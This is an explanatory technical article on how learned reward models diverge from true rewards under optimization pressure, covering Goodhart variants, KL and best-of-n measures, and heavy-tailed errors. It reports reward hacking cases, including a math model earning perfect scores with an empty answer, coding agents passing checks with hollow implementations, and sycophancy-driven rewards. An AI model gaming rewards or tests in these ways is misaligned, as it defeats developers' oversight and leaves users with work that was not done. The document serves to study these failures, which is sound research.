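# How agreement between learned and true rewards decays under increasing optimization pressure

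## What do agreement and optimization pressure mean for a learned reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a number attached to each thing the system does. For many tasks, nobody can write down the true reward, which expresses what people want. Developers instead optimize a proxy reward, which they write by hand or learn from human data. A proxy can match the true reward closely on ordinary behavior but poorly once the system has been heavily optimized for it. Past some point, increasing the proxy reward may reduce the true reward, which researchers call overoptimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

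For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained reward models (neural networks that output a score) to predict which summary a person would pick. On summaries from a language model that had only learned to imitate human-written ones, the reward models agreed with labelers nearly as often as labelers agreed with each other. The reward model with 6.7 billion parameters picked the same summary as a labeler 69.7% of the time, and a smaller one with 1.3 billion parameters did so 67.5% of the time. Two labelers picked the same summary 70.8% of the time.

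The same team also trained summarizers against an earlier version of the smaller reward model, varying how strongly they optimized. Labelers judged that light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavy optimization, the summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and continued in the same style. Summaries of other posts followed nearly the same template. These summaries still conveyed the rough gist, but no labeler would have chosen them. The comparison data covered a fairly narrow range of summaries, and text like this was presumably well outside it.

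*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. One of them, from the Qwen family, seemed sensitive to errors in ordinary solutions. When the researchers changed the numbers in a question but left the solution alone, its score fell by 0.85 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was much worse at detecting that a solution belonged to a different question altogether. The researchers then trained a small language model to maximize its score on problems from a hard school competition. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The language model had learned to write only one sentence, a promise to solve the problem step by step. This got a perfect score because each solution was given the score of its worst step, and a solution that makes no mathematical claims has no wrong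 step. The language model was poor at these problems to begin with, so it had little accuracy to lose, but that doesn't explain why an empty answer got a perfect score.

Agreement between proxy and true reward can fail in two ways. Their correlation can weaken while true reward still rises, or true reward can fall. The garbled summaries are an example of the second failure. The first, milder one appears in a policy that Stiennon and colleagues counted as a success. On pairs of summaries from their optimized 6.7-billion-parameter model, the large reward model matched labelers only 62.3% of the time, down from 69.7%. Yet people preferred that model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length. Labelers also agreed less with one another on these pairs (60.4%, with a wide margin of error), so part of the drop probably occurred because the summaries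 had become harder to tell apart.

### Return and occupancy

The standard model of a task that unfolds over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards, and $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return.

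What a policy does over a whole run fits into one list of numbers, its occupancy measure. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the discounted frequency with which the policy takes each action in each state:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

Expected return follows by changing the order of summation. Instead of adding up rewards moment by moment, one adds them up over state-action pairs, each weighted by how often the policy gets there:

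$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} P(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi)\, R(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

A policy's return is linear in its occupancy measure. If one policy's occupancy measure lies halfway between those of two others, its return lies halfway between theirs for any reward. We can therefore treat policies as points in a many-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies, and a reward as a direction in that space. Optimizing the reward means moving as far as possible in that direction within the solid.

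When a language model answers a single prompt, the decision process has only one step. The prompt is the state, and the whole response is the action. The occupancy measure for a prompt and response is how often the prompt comes up times the probability that the model gives that response to it.

### Learning a reward from people

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a decision process without its reward, along with demonstrations from an expert, and searches for a reward under which the expert's behavior is optimal or close to it. In the notation above, the expert's occupancy measure should score at least as high under $R$ as every other policy's. That condition alone is weak, since a reward of zero everywhere meets it, so practical methods add an assumption about how people err. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, under which the demonstrator takes an action with probability proportional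 to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $Q^*$ is the best return still available after that action and $\alpha$ sets how noisy the choices are. Mistakes that lose more return are therefore less likely.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change how it ranks policies, and neither does potential shaping, which adds a term that rewards progress and subtracts the same amount when progress is lost. The harmful ambiguity concerns states the expert never entered. A demonstration is evidence that the expert stayed away from these states, but it provides little information about how bad each one is.

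Pairwise comparisons are the usual source for language models. The Bradley-Terry model turns scores into choice probabilities. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_0)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over pairs of winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$. Stiennon and colleagues used this loss in 2020, and Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, still build on it. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point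 is arbitrary. The average also runs over the pairs that people happened to compare. A response unlike any in the data gets a score too, but the loss never checked it.

### Three kinds of agreement

To say that a learned reward "agrees" with the true one can mean at least three things.

The weakest claim of agreement is that the two rewards correlate over a stated distribution of behavior. Testing it involves drawing states and actions, or responses, from some source, scoring them with both rewards, and measuring how closely the scores move together. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a claim of this kind. Another is EPIC, a distance between rewards introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020). EPIC removes the effect of potential shaping and then computes $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the resulting rewards over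 a chosen distribution. The value of any such measure depends on the distribution used and can change with it.

Agreement in ranking policies is much more demanding. It requires that for any two policies, the one with the higher proxy return also has the higher true return, and that policies tied under one reward are tied under the other. Geometrically, the two rewards must point in the same direction after removing the components that don't affect how policies are ranked. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

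A developer ultimately cares about the true return of the policy that maximizes the proxy. If the proxy and the true reward rank all policies the same way, that policy is also the best under the true reward. The converse is false, because two rewards can share a best policy but rank all the others differently.

High correlation guarantees neither, and linearity shows why. Write $R_0$ for the true reward and $R_1$ for the proxy. For any policy,

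$$J_1(\pi) - J_0(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\,\big(R_1(s,a) - R_0(s,a)\big).$$

The proxy's errors matter in proportion to how often $\pi$ encounters them. A test on ordinary behavior weights the same errors by the occupancy measure of the base policy, the policy before optimization. Optimization then shifts the weights toward places where the proxy is high, including those where it is too high. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that any test set can validate a learned reward only on its own distribution, and that optimizing the reward necessarily changes the distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the resulting mismatch in prediction quality the reward-model generalization gap.

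Suppose the true rewards of the base policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy equals the true reward except on one response in a million. Those rare responses have a true reward of 0, but the proxy gives them 1.1, slightly more than it gives any other response. The correlation between the two rewards over the base policy's responses is about 0.99999, and a held-out test of 10,000 comparisons has a 2% chance of containing even one flawed response. Yet the policy that maximizes the proxy produces only these flawed responses, so its true return is 0.

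Common flaws can also go unnoticed. In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, first noticed in GPT-5.1, partly to a reward used to train a "Nerdy" personality. The reward had unintentionally favored metaphors involving these creatures. A single mention looked harmless, but training made the mentions more frequent.

Correlation can still be a useful predictor. Gleave and colleagues found that the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted the return of policies trained on the learned reward, even in an unseen test environment. *STARC* proves that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss of true return, as that paper defines it. The two findings are compatible because Gleave and colleagues tested only the rewards that a handful of learning methods produced, while a bound would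 have to hold for every reward at the same EPIC distance. Wulfe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that EPIC can also be unreliable in practice, because computing it requires querying the learned reward on transitions outside its training distribution, where its values may be inaccurate.

### Measures of optimization pressure

How far the weights shift depends on how hard one optimizes. The simplest method is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so $n$ measures the optimization pressure. In the made-up example, best-of-1,000 almost never draws a flawed response, and average true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.998. At $n$ = 60,000, it draws and selects a flawed response about 6% of the time, and the average falls to 0.94, then to 0.37 at $n$ = 1,000,000.

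A more general measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimized policy $\pi$ from the base policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The KL divergence of the optimized policy from the initial policy is the average, over the optimized policy's responses, of the log of the ratio between each response's probability under the optimized policy and its probability under the initial one. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) and much of the experimental literature treat this quantity as the degree of optimization.

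For best-of-$n$ there is a formula. Replace each response by its rank $u$ under the base policy, the share of responses that score no higher. Ranks of ordinary draws are uniform between 0 and 1, while the highest of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. The log ratio of the two densities is $\log n + (n-1)\log u$, and the average of $\log u$ for the highest of $n$ draws is $-1/n$. Hence

$$KL = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

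For $n$ = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. For $n$ = 1,000 it gives 5.9 nats, and for $n$ = 60,000 it gives 10.0. Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 adds only about four nats.

The formula is in general only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large $n$ becomes, selection can at most make the better output certain, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is exact if no two responses share a score, there are infinitely many possible responses, and the distribution function of the scores is continuous and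 strictly increasing. Real language models meet these conditions only approximately. The size of the error depends on how often sampled responses repeat. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no response has probability above $\delta$, the formula overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. At $n$ = 1,000, a $\delta$ of five in a billion keeps the error within 0.01 nats. Paragraph-length answers usually have probabilities well below that, but multiple-choice answers do not.

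In reinforcement learning the developer sets the pressure through a penalty. The usual objective for language models is expected proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base policy, and its exact solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A smaller $\beta$ means stronger pressure. One extra point of proxy reward multiplies a response's relative odds by about 2.7 when $\beta$ = 1 and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ = 0.1. For general decision processes, Karwowski and colleagues define pressure as $\lambda = e^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is either the weight on a bonus for random action or the noise level in a Boltzmann policy. At zero pressure, the policy acts at random under this definition and like the base policy under a KL penalty.

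These scales do not convert into one another, and KL divergence in particular cannot be used to compare pressure across methods. It limits how much optimization can raise the proxy score but does not measure how much it did. Mroueh proves that if proxy scores under the base policy have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, no policy at a given KL can raise the average proxy score by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\,KL}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of those scores. Best-of-$n$ comes close to that bound. With normally distributed scores, the best of 16 draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the bound is 1.92. Reinforcement learning can fall far short of the bound, because changes in wording or format can add to the KL without affecting either reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior a great deal while adding very little KL.

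Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-$n$, both to improve and to overoptimize. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that, at equal average proxy reward, labelers judged the two methods' summaries to be of similar quality, though the reinforcement-learning policy was further from its starting point. Their garbled summaries came from a policy at a KL of about 250. By the formula, best-of-$n$ would need roughly $10^{109}$ draws to reach that KL.

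KL still orders runs well within one method, and Gao and colleagues found clean trends using it. To compare methods, they suggest using the proxy score itself, since both methods increase it. Measured this way, reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ give much closer results, but they still differ. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-$n$ for the same gain in gold reward (the score of a fixed reward model standing in for the true reward), but it later peaked at a higher gold reward.

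## How do noise, extrapolation and mistaken causes weaken the agreement?

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, described four ways that optimization can bring out a proxy's errors. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more exactly, using "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is noisy, so choosing options with high proxy scores also favors those whose scores were raised by error. In extremal Goodhart, the highest scores lie in a region where the relationship seen in ordinary cases no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not raise the goal. Noise and extrapolation can weaken the agreement even when a developer only selects among existing options, as in best-of-$n$ sampling,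 whereas causal Goodhart requires an intervention that changes the options themselves.

The remaining type, adversarial Goodhart, involves another agent with its own goals. The usual example is a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Gao and colleagues did not expect this type in their 2022 experiments because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They warned that their results might not carry over to models that can.

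### Selection for noise

Suppose the proxy reward of a response is its true reward plus a random error, $P = T + Z$, where $T$ and $Z$ are independent and both follow normal distributions. What true reward should we expect from a response with proxy reward $p$? For any number $k$, the covariance between $T - kP$ and $P$ is $\mathrm{Var}(T) - k\,(\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(Z))$. It is zero when

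$$k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. With this $k$, then, the average of $T - kP$ is the same whatever the value of $P$, which gives

$$E[T \mid P = p] = E[T] + k\,(p - E[P]).$$

Each extra point of proxy reward brings $k$ points of true reward on average, and the rest is error. Gao and colleagues give the same formula and show that it still holds approximately when the error isn't normal, as long as it stays within narrow bounds.

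Suppose the true reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its correlation with the proxy is 0.8. Then $k = 0.8^2 = 0.64$, and the proxy's standard deviation is 1/0.8 = 1.25. Suppose also that we keep only the 1% of responses with the highest proxy reward. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the proxy reward of these responses averages 1.25 × 2.67 = 3.33. Their true reward averages 0.64 × 3.33 = 2.13, and the other 1.20 points are error. Selecting the top 1% by true reward instead would give an average true reward of 2.67.

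Meanwhile the correlation drops sharply. Within the top 1%, the variance of the proxy is only 9.7% of what it was. The part of the true reward that the proxy predicts shrinks accordingly, from a variance of 0.64 to 0.062, while the unpredictable part keeps its variance of 0.36. The correlation is the square root of the predictable share:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.062}{0.062 + 0.36}} \approx 0.38.$$

In the top 0.01%, the correlation is down to 0.29, but true reward averages 3.17.

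So agreement decays while true reward keeps rising. An extra point of proxy reward still predicts 0.64 extra points of true reward, so the proxy hasn't really become a worse guide. Agreement falls because the selected responses have similar proxy scores, so error accounts for more of the differences among them. This may explain some of the drop in agreement that Stiennon and colleagues found on optimized summaries. A low correlation among optimized outputs is therefore weak evidence of harm.

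If noise were the only reason proxies failed, more optimization would always increase the true reward, though the developer would get less of it than the proxy score suggests. This holds only if the noise is well-behaved, because rare, very large errors can cancel the gain.

### Extrapolation beyond the familiar region

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two kinds of extremal Goodhart, one of which comes from a model that is too simple. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a narrow range, so a straight line fits well there and badly elsewhere. Suppose the quality of an answer is $L - L^2/20$, where $L$ is its length in hundreds of words. For answers spread evenly between 100 and 300 words, the correlation between length and quality is above 0.999. But quality peaks at 1,000 words, and a 2,000-word answer is no better than an empty one. Gao and colleagues use answer length as their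 example of extremal Goodhart, and mention that in other experiments their optimized policies wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better.

The other kind is a change of regime, where the relationship is different outside the observed region. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings stop tracking wind damage. Because this fault appears only in storms, no amount of data from ordinary winds would reveal it, whereas more precise data from the familiar range could in principle reveal the curve in the relationship between length and quality.

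Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to work through in full. A model has three possible responses to a prompt:

| Response | Probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Flawed | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy is 60% true reward and 40% a spurious score, and the flawed response has a very high spurious score. Under the base policy, true reward averages 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743, and proxy reward averages 0.552. Their standard deviations are 0.156 and 0.0704, and their covariance is 0.00967, so their correlation is 0.00967 / (0.156 × 0.0704) ≈ 0.88.

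Now apply best-of-$n$ sampling. The flawed response wins whenever it appears among the $n$ draws, which has probability $1 - 0.98^n$. The mediocre response wins only if all draws are mediocre, with probability $0.49^n$. The good one wins in the remaining cases, with probability $0.98^n - 0.49^n$. Average true reward is therefore

$$0.4\,(1 - 0.98^n) + 0.9\,(0.98^n - 0.49^n) + 0.6 \cdot 0.49^n = 0.4 + 0.5 \cdot 0.98^n - 0.3 \cdot 0.49^n.$$

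The last term vanishes quickly, as the mediocre response drops out. The middle term shrinks slowly, as the flawed response takes over.

| $n$ | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Correlation among winning responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 | −0.87 |
| 19 | 0.626 | 0.741 | −1.00 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 | −1.00 |

True reward peaks at $n$ = 4 and is below its starting value from $n$ = 19 onward. Up to the peak, the example looks like selection for noise, because correlation falls while true reward rises. Beyond the peak, few mediocre responses remain to be replaced, so more draws mainly make the flawed response win more often. When it wins in place of a good one, proxy reward rises by 0.02 points and true reward falls by 0.5.

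Gans applied a KL penalty instead of best-of-$n$ and proved that true reward ends up below its starting value if the penalty is weak enough. With these numbers, true reward peaks at about 0.862 when the penalty weight $\beta$ is near 0.035, and it falls back to its starting value of 0.743 only when $\beta$ drops to about 0.008. The penalty has to be this weak because the flawed response's learned reward is only slightly higher than the next best, so only strong optimization pressure favors it by much.

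The proxy would do well on a validation test here, because it correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different responses drawn from the base policy. A test with 1,000 such pairs would contain about 75 errors, so the flaw is common enough to show up. But every error involves the same response, which has the highest proxy reward of all. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this pattern, but sorting the errors by proxy score would.

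### Raising a feature that is not a cause

Answer length can also mislead even at ordinary lengths. Gao and colleagues imagine that informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model might then learn to give longer answers higher scores, and optimization would lengthen the answers without improving them.

Held-out data cannot show whether a learned reward has mistaken a correlate of quality for a cause. Suppose length and quality have a correlation of 0.8 across ordinary answers. Informativeness may produce both, with length having no effect of its own, or the extra length may itself make answers better. Both explanations fit the same joint distribution of length and quality, so a larger sample from that distribution would not help to choose between them. Picking the longest of several answers works equally well either way, because an answer one standard deviation longer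 than average is 0.8 standard deviations better on average. But if every answer were padded with one standard deviation of extra text, quality would rise by 0.8 standard deviations if length is the cause and would not rise at all if informativeness is. A developer can run this experiment by padding real answers and asking people to compare them with the originals.

The effect on true reward depends on what the intervention changes. Manheim and Garrabrant take their examples from schools. A teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills will raise their scores on two different tests. This will probably weaken the correlation between the scores, because it changes one of the things that made students do well on both, but it doesn't necessarily leave anyone worse off. A teacher who alters the grades raises the measure without affecting learning. Padding an answer is like altering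 grades, but it also wastes the reader's time, so it can lower true reward.

A reward model can learn to reward length even when preferences depend only on content. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case in which a hidden variable influences both the quality of a response's content and its length. The reward model receives a noisy measure of content and an exact measure of length. Length carries information about quality that the noisy measure lacks, so the fitted reward gives it a positive weight, and padding a response then increases its reward.

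Suppose the hidden variable, the separate variation in content and in length, and the measurement noise all have a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of quality is then 0.6 times the measured content plus 0.2 times the length, and it explains 70% of the variance in quality. The best prediction that ignores length explains only 67%. A reward that includes length would therefore do better on a held-out test, even though padding can exploit it. If content were measured exactly, the best weight on length would be zero, so in this example the causal mistake improves prediction only because of the noise.

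In the simulation, adjusting statistically for length brings the weight on length to about zero, but this requires knowing which feature to adjust for. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines a less obvious case, in which comparisons follow one of two objectives and the objective correlates with the type of prompt. A reward model may then treat the type of prompt as if it affected the reward. The researchers added a second network to predict the objective from the reward model's internal representation, and trained the representation to make that prediction fail. Their reward model then did better on examples where the usual correlation no longer held, but this method also requires knowing what to remove.

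Such failures can severely reduce a language model's true performance. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning in three settings. With a reward biased toward length, true performance peaked early and then declined while the proxy kept rising. In coding tasks where the model could exploit the tests, true performance collapsed to below its level before reinforcement learning. With a reward that favored sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear, true performance and the proxy rose together for much of the training and separated only late, so a check halfway through would not have revealed the problem.

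### Causal confusion in learned rewards

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the most systematic study of such mistakes. It used three simulated robotics tasks, each with a known true reward: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The researchers recorded runs of an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in, and used the true reward to decide which run in each pair was better. They trained a reward network on 52,326 of these comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

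| Task | Held-out accuracy of the learned reward | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On every task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the successful policy did (45.0 against 3.4 on the reaching task), so poor optimization was not the reason it failed.

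That policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. Joint speed has no effect on the true reward in this task, but in the recorded runs, states with fast joints happened to have slightly higher true reward, and the network had learned to reward speed slightly. The recorded runs contained no spinning this fast, so nothing in the data corrected the mistake, and at such speeds even a small bonus for speed becomes a large reward. When the arm wasn't spinning, the learned reward still ranked a run that ended with the arm folded below one that reached the target.

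The feeding failure had a different cause. The true reward depends on the spoon's distance from the mouth, in either direction. Most recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the two positions instead of a shorter distance. The two are equivalent while the spoon is in front of the mouth. But the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot got a higher learned reward by moving the spoon toward the back of the head.

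Tien and colleagues then removed inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, which greatly improved the reaching policy. This didn't help with feeding, where the position of the spoon does matter but the network had learned the wrong relationship. When the reward network had no information about the food, which is relevant to the true reward, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without that information. In the scratching task, neither more data nor a larger network was enough, but it helped to add an input indicating whether the robot had just made a correct scratching motion.

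Errors in the preferences led to worse policies, and validation accuracy did not reveal the problem. The researchers simulated several kinds of imperfect judge, including one who chose with some randomness and one who skipped pairs in which both runs were bad. With either judge, the learned reward was at least as accurate on held-out comparisons as with a perfect judge, yet the policies were far worse. Some reward networks with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than networks with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data.

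The EPIC distance gave a similar result. Over the behavior in the training data, rewards learned from imperfect judges were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect judges, but over the behavior that appeared during reinforcement learning, they were further away.

These experiments used simulated preferences and small reward networks, and the researchers chose the tasks because they exhibit the problem. We therefore can't infer from the results how common the problem is. But the experiments do show that near-total failure is possible even with over 95% accuracy on tens of thousands of comparisons.

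*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of mistake reward confusion. A perfect reward would prevent it, but would not prevent goal misgeneralization, in which the policy learns the wrong goal even though the reward is correct during training. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always on the right during training, and agents learned to run to the right instead of to the coin.

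### Is the taxonomy sound?

Regressional Goodhart is an awkward example of Goodhart's law. With independent Gaussian noise, the proxy predicts true reward as well for the highest-scoring responses as for any others, and the response with the highest proxy reward is still the best choice. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, counts a disappointing result as a Goodhart failure only if, with hindsight, we should have acted differently. By that definition, noise of equal size on every response causes no Goodhart failure.

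Manheim and Garrabrant include noise because it cannot be avoided: any inexact measure diverges from the goal among the highest scores. A better reason is that scores can differ in reliability. Suppose again that the true reward has mean 0 and variance 1. Response A has a proxy reward of 3 with an error variance of 0.56, and response B has 4 with an error variance of 3. By the formula above, A's expected true reward is 0.64 × 3 = 1.92, while B's is only 0.25 × 4 = 1. Choosing the higher score is now a mistake, and anyone who knew the error variances would choose A. Reward models are probably least reliable on unusual responses, so noise and extrapolation are hard to separate in practice.

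Extrapolation and mistaken causes also overlap. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both. The flawed response in Gans's example is a case of extremal Goodhart because it is rare and has an extreme score, but a spurious feature raises that score, which seems causal. The spinning arm combines a feature that has no effect on the reward with speeds far outside the data. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the types often occur together, and that a mistake about causes can produce regressional or extremal effects when there is selection but no intervention.

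A plot of true reward against proxy reward gives little evidence of why their agreement weakens. If true reward falls, equal Gaussian noise cannot fully explain the fall, but extrapolation or a mistaken cause could. Gao and colleagues expected causal failures to look like regressional ones in their experiments. However, true performance rose and then fell in the length-biased run in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, which suggests that causal failures do not always look like regressional ones.

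For language models, selection and intervention are hard to tell apart. The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective is a kind of selection, because it only changes how often the model gives each response. If the proxy depended on length alone, this solution would produce more long answers, but the average quality of answers of any given length would stay the same. Actual training only approximates this solution by adjusting a network's weights, and the network may learn to pad its answers because that is easier than making them more informative. Whether a spurious feature does harm can therefore depend on the training method as well as the reward.

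Accounts of causal Goodhart also differ on whether it requires a misunderstanding. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that it doesn't, because the action itself changes the relationship. Someone with a correct model of wind speeds may still build so many windmills that the wind slows down. Mateusz argues that all Goodhart problems come from mistakes about a causal diagram, and that no action can break a complete one. A diagram that included the effect of windmills on wind would have predicted the slowdown. The mistakes can concern structure (which variables affect which), function (what form the effect takes) or randomness (how the unexplained part varies). These categories sort the robot failures more neatly. Rewarding joint speed is an error of structure, and rewarding the signed difference is an error of function.

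The meanings of these terms have also changed. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a paper about coding agents, uses "regressional" for a correlation that weakens under optimization pressure and "extremal" for outcomes that get worse past some threshold. These definitions describe how the two rewards change but not why. The paper classifies 2,243 agent runs with hollow implementations as extremal. These runs passed the automatic check without doing the work. Under the original definitions, many of them could equally be called causal, since the agent raised the measure directly. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example from outside machine learning that is also hard to classify. When people give in more easily to someone who acts high-status, the effect seems partly adversarial and partly regressional.

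The categories are most useful to developers as a guide to what to test. Developers can measure label noise by collecting several labels for the same response. Finding extrapolation errors requires people to judge responses from the optimized policy, and finding mistaken causes requires editing a response to change only one feature. Held-out comparisons from the base policy therefore reveal neither extrapolation errors nor mistaken causes.

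## When do rare, very large errors cancel all the gain?

If the errors in a proxy reward are normally distributed with the same spread for every response, stronger selection still finds better responses, because very large errors are rare. A normal error exceeds five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million draws. Many real quantities, such as financial returns, take extreme values far more often. If a proxy's errors do too, the responses with the highest proxy reward may be no better than average.

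### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability $\Pr(X > t)$ for large $t$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} e^{at} \Pr(X > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0,$$

which means that its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Power laws such as $1/t^2$ are heavy-tailed, and so is the log-normal distribution. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. At $t$ = 50, $1/t^2$ is 1 in 2,500, while $e^{-t}$ is about 2 in $10^{22}$.

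When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is extreme and the other is ordinary. Proxy reward is the sum of true reward and error. If the error has a much heavier tail, a huge proxy reward most likely comes from a huge error and an ordinary true reward.

### Large proxy gains at almost no KL

The first theorem of Kwa and colleagues shows that, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean while its KL divergence from the original is arbitrarily small.

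Suppose that proxy reward under the base policy follows $\Pr(X > t) = 1/t^2$ for $t \geq 1$. Its mean is 2, and the outcomes above any $t$ average $2t$. Outcomes above 10,000 have a probability of one in 100 million and average 20,000. Now raise their total probability to 0.001 and scale everything else down slightly. The mean rises by about 0.001 × 20,000 = 20. Only two probability ratios have changed, so the KL divergence is

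$$0.001 \log \frac{0.001}{0.00000001} + 0.999 \log \frac{0.999}{0.99999999} \approx 0.0115 - 0.0010 = 0.0105 \text{ nats}.$$

Going further out makes the same gain cheaper, or a larger gain almost as cheap:

| Outcomes above | New probability | Rise in mean proxy reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 20 | 0.00015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.020 |

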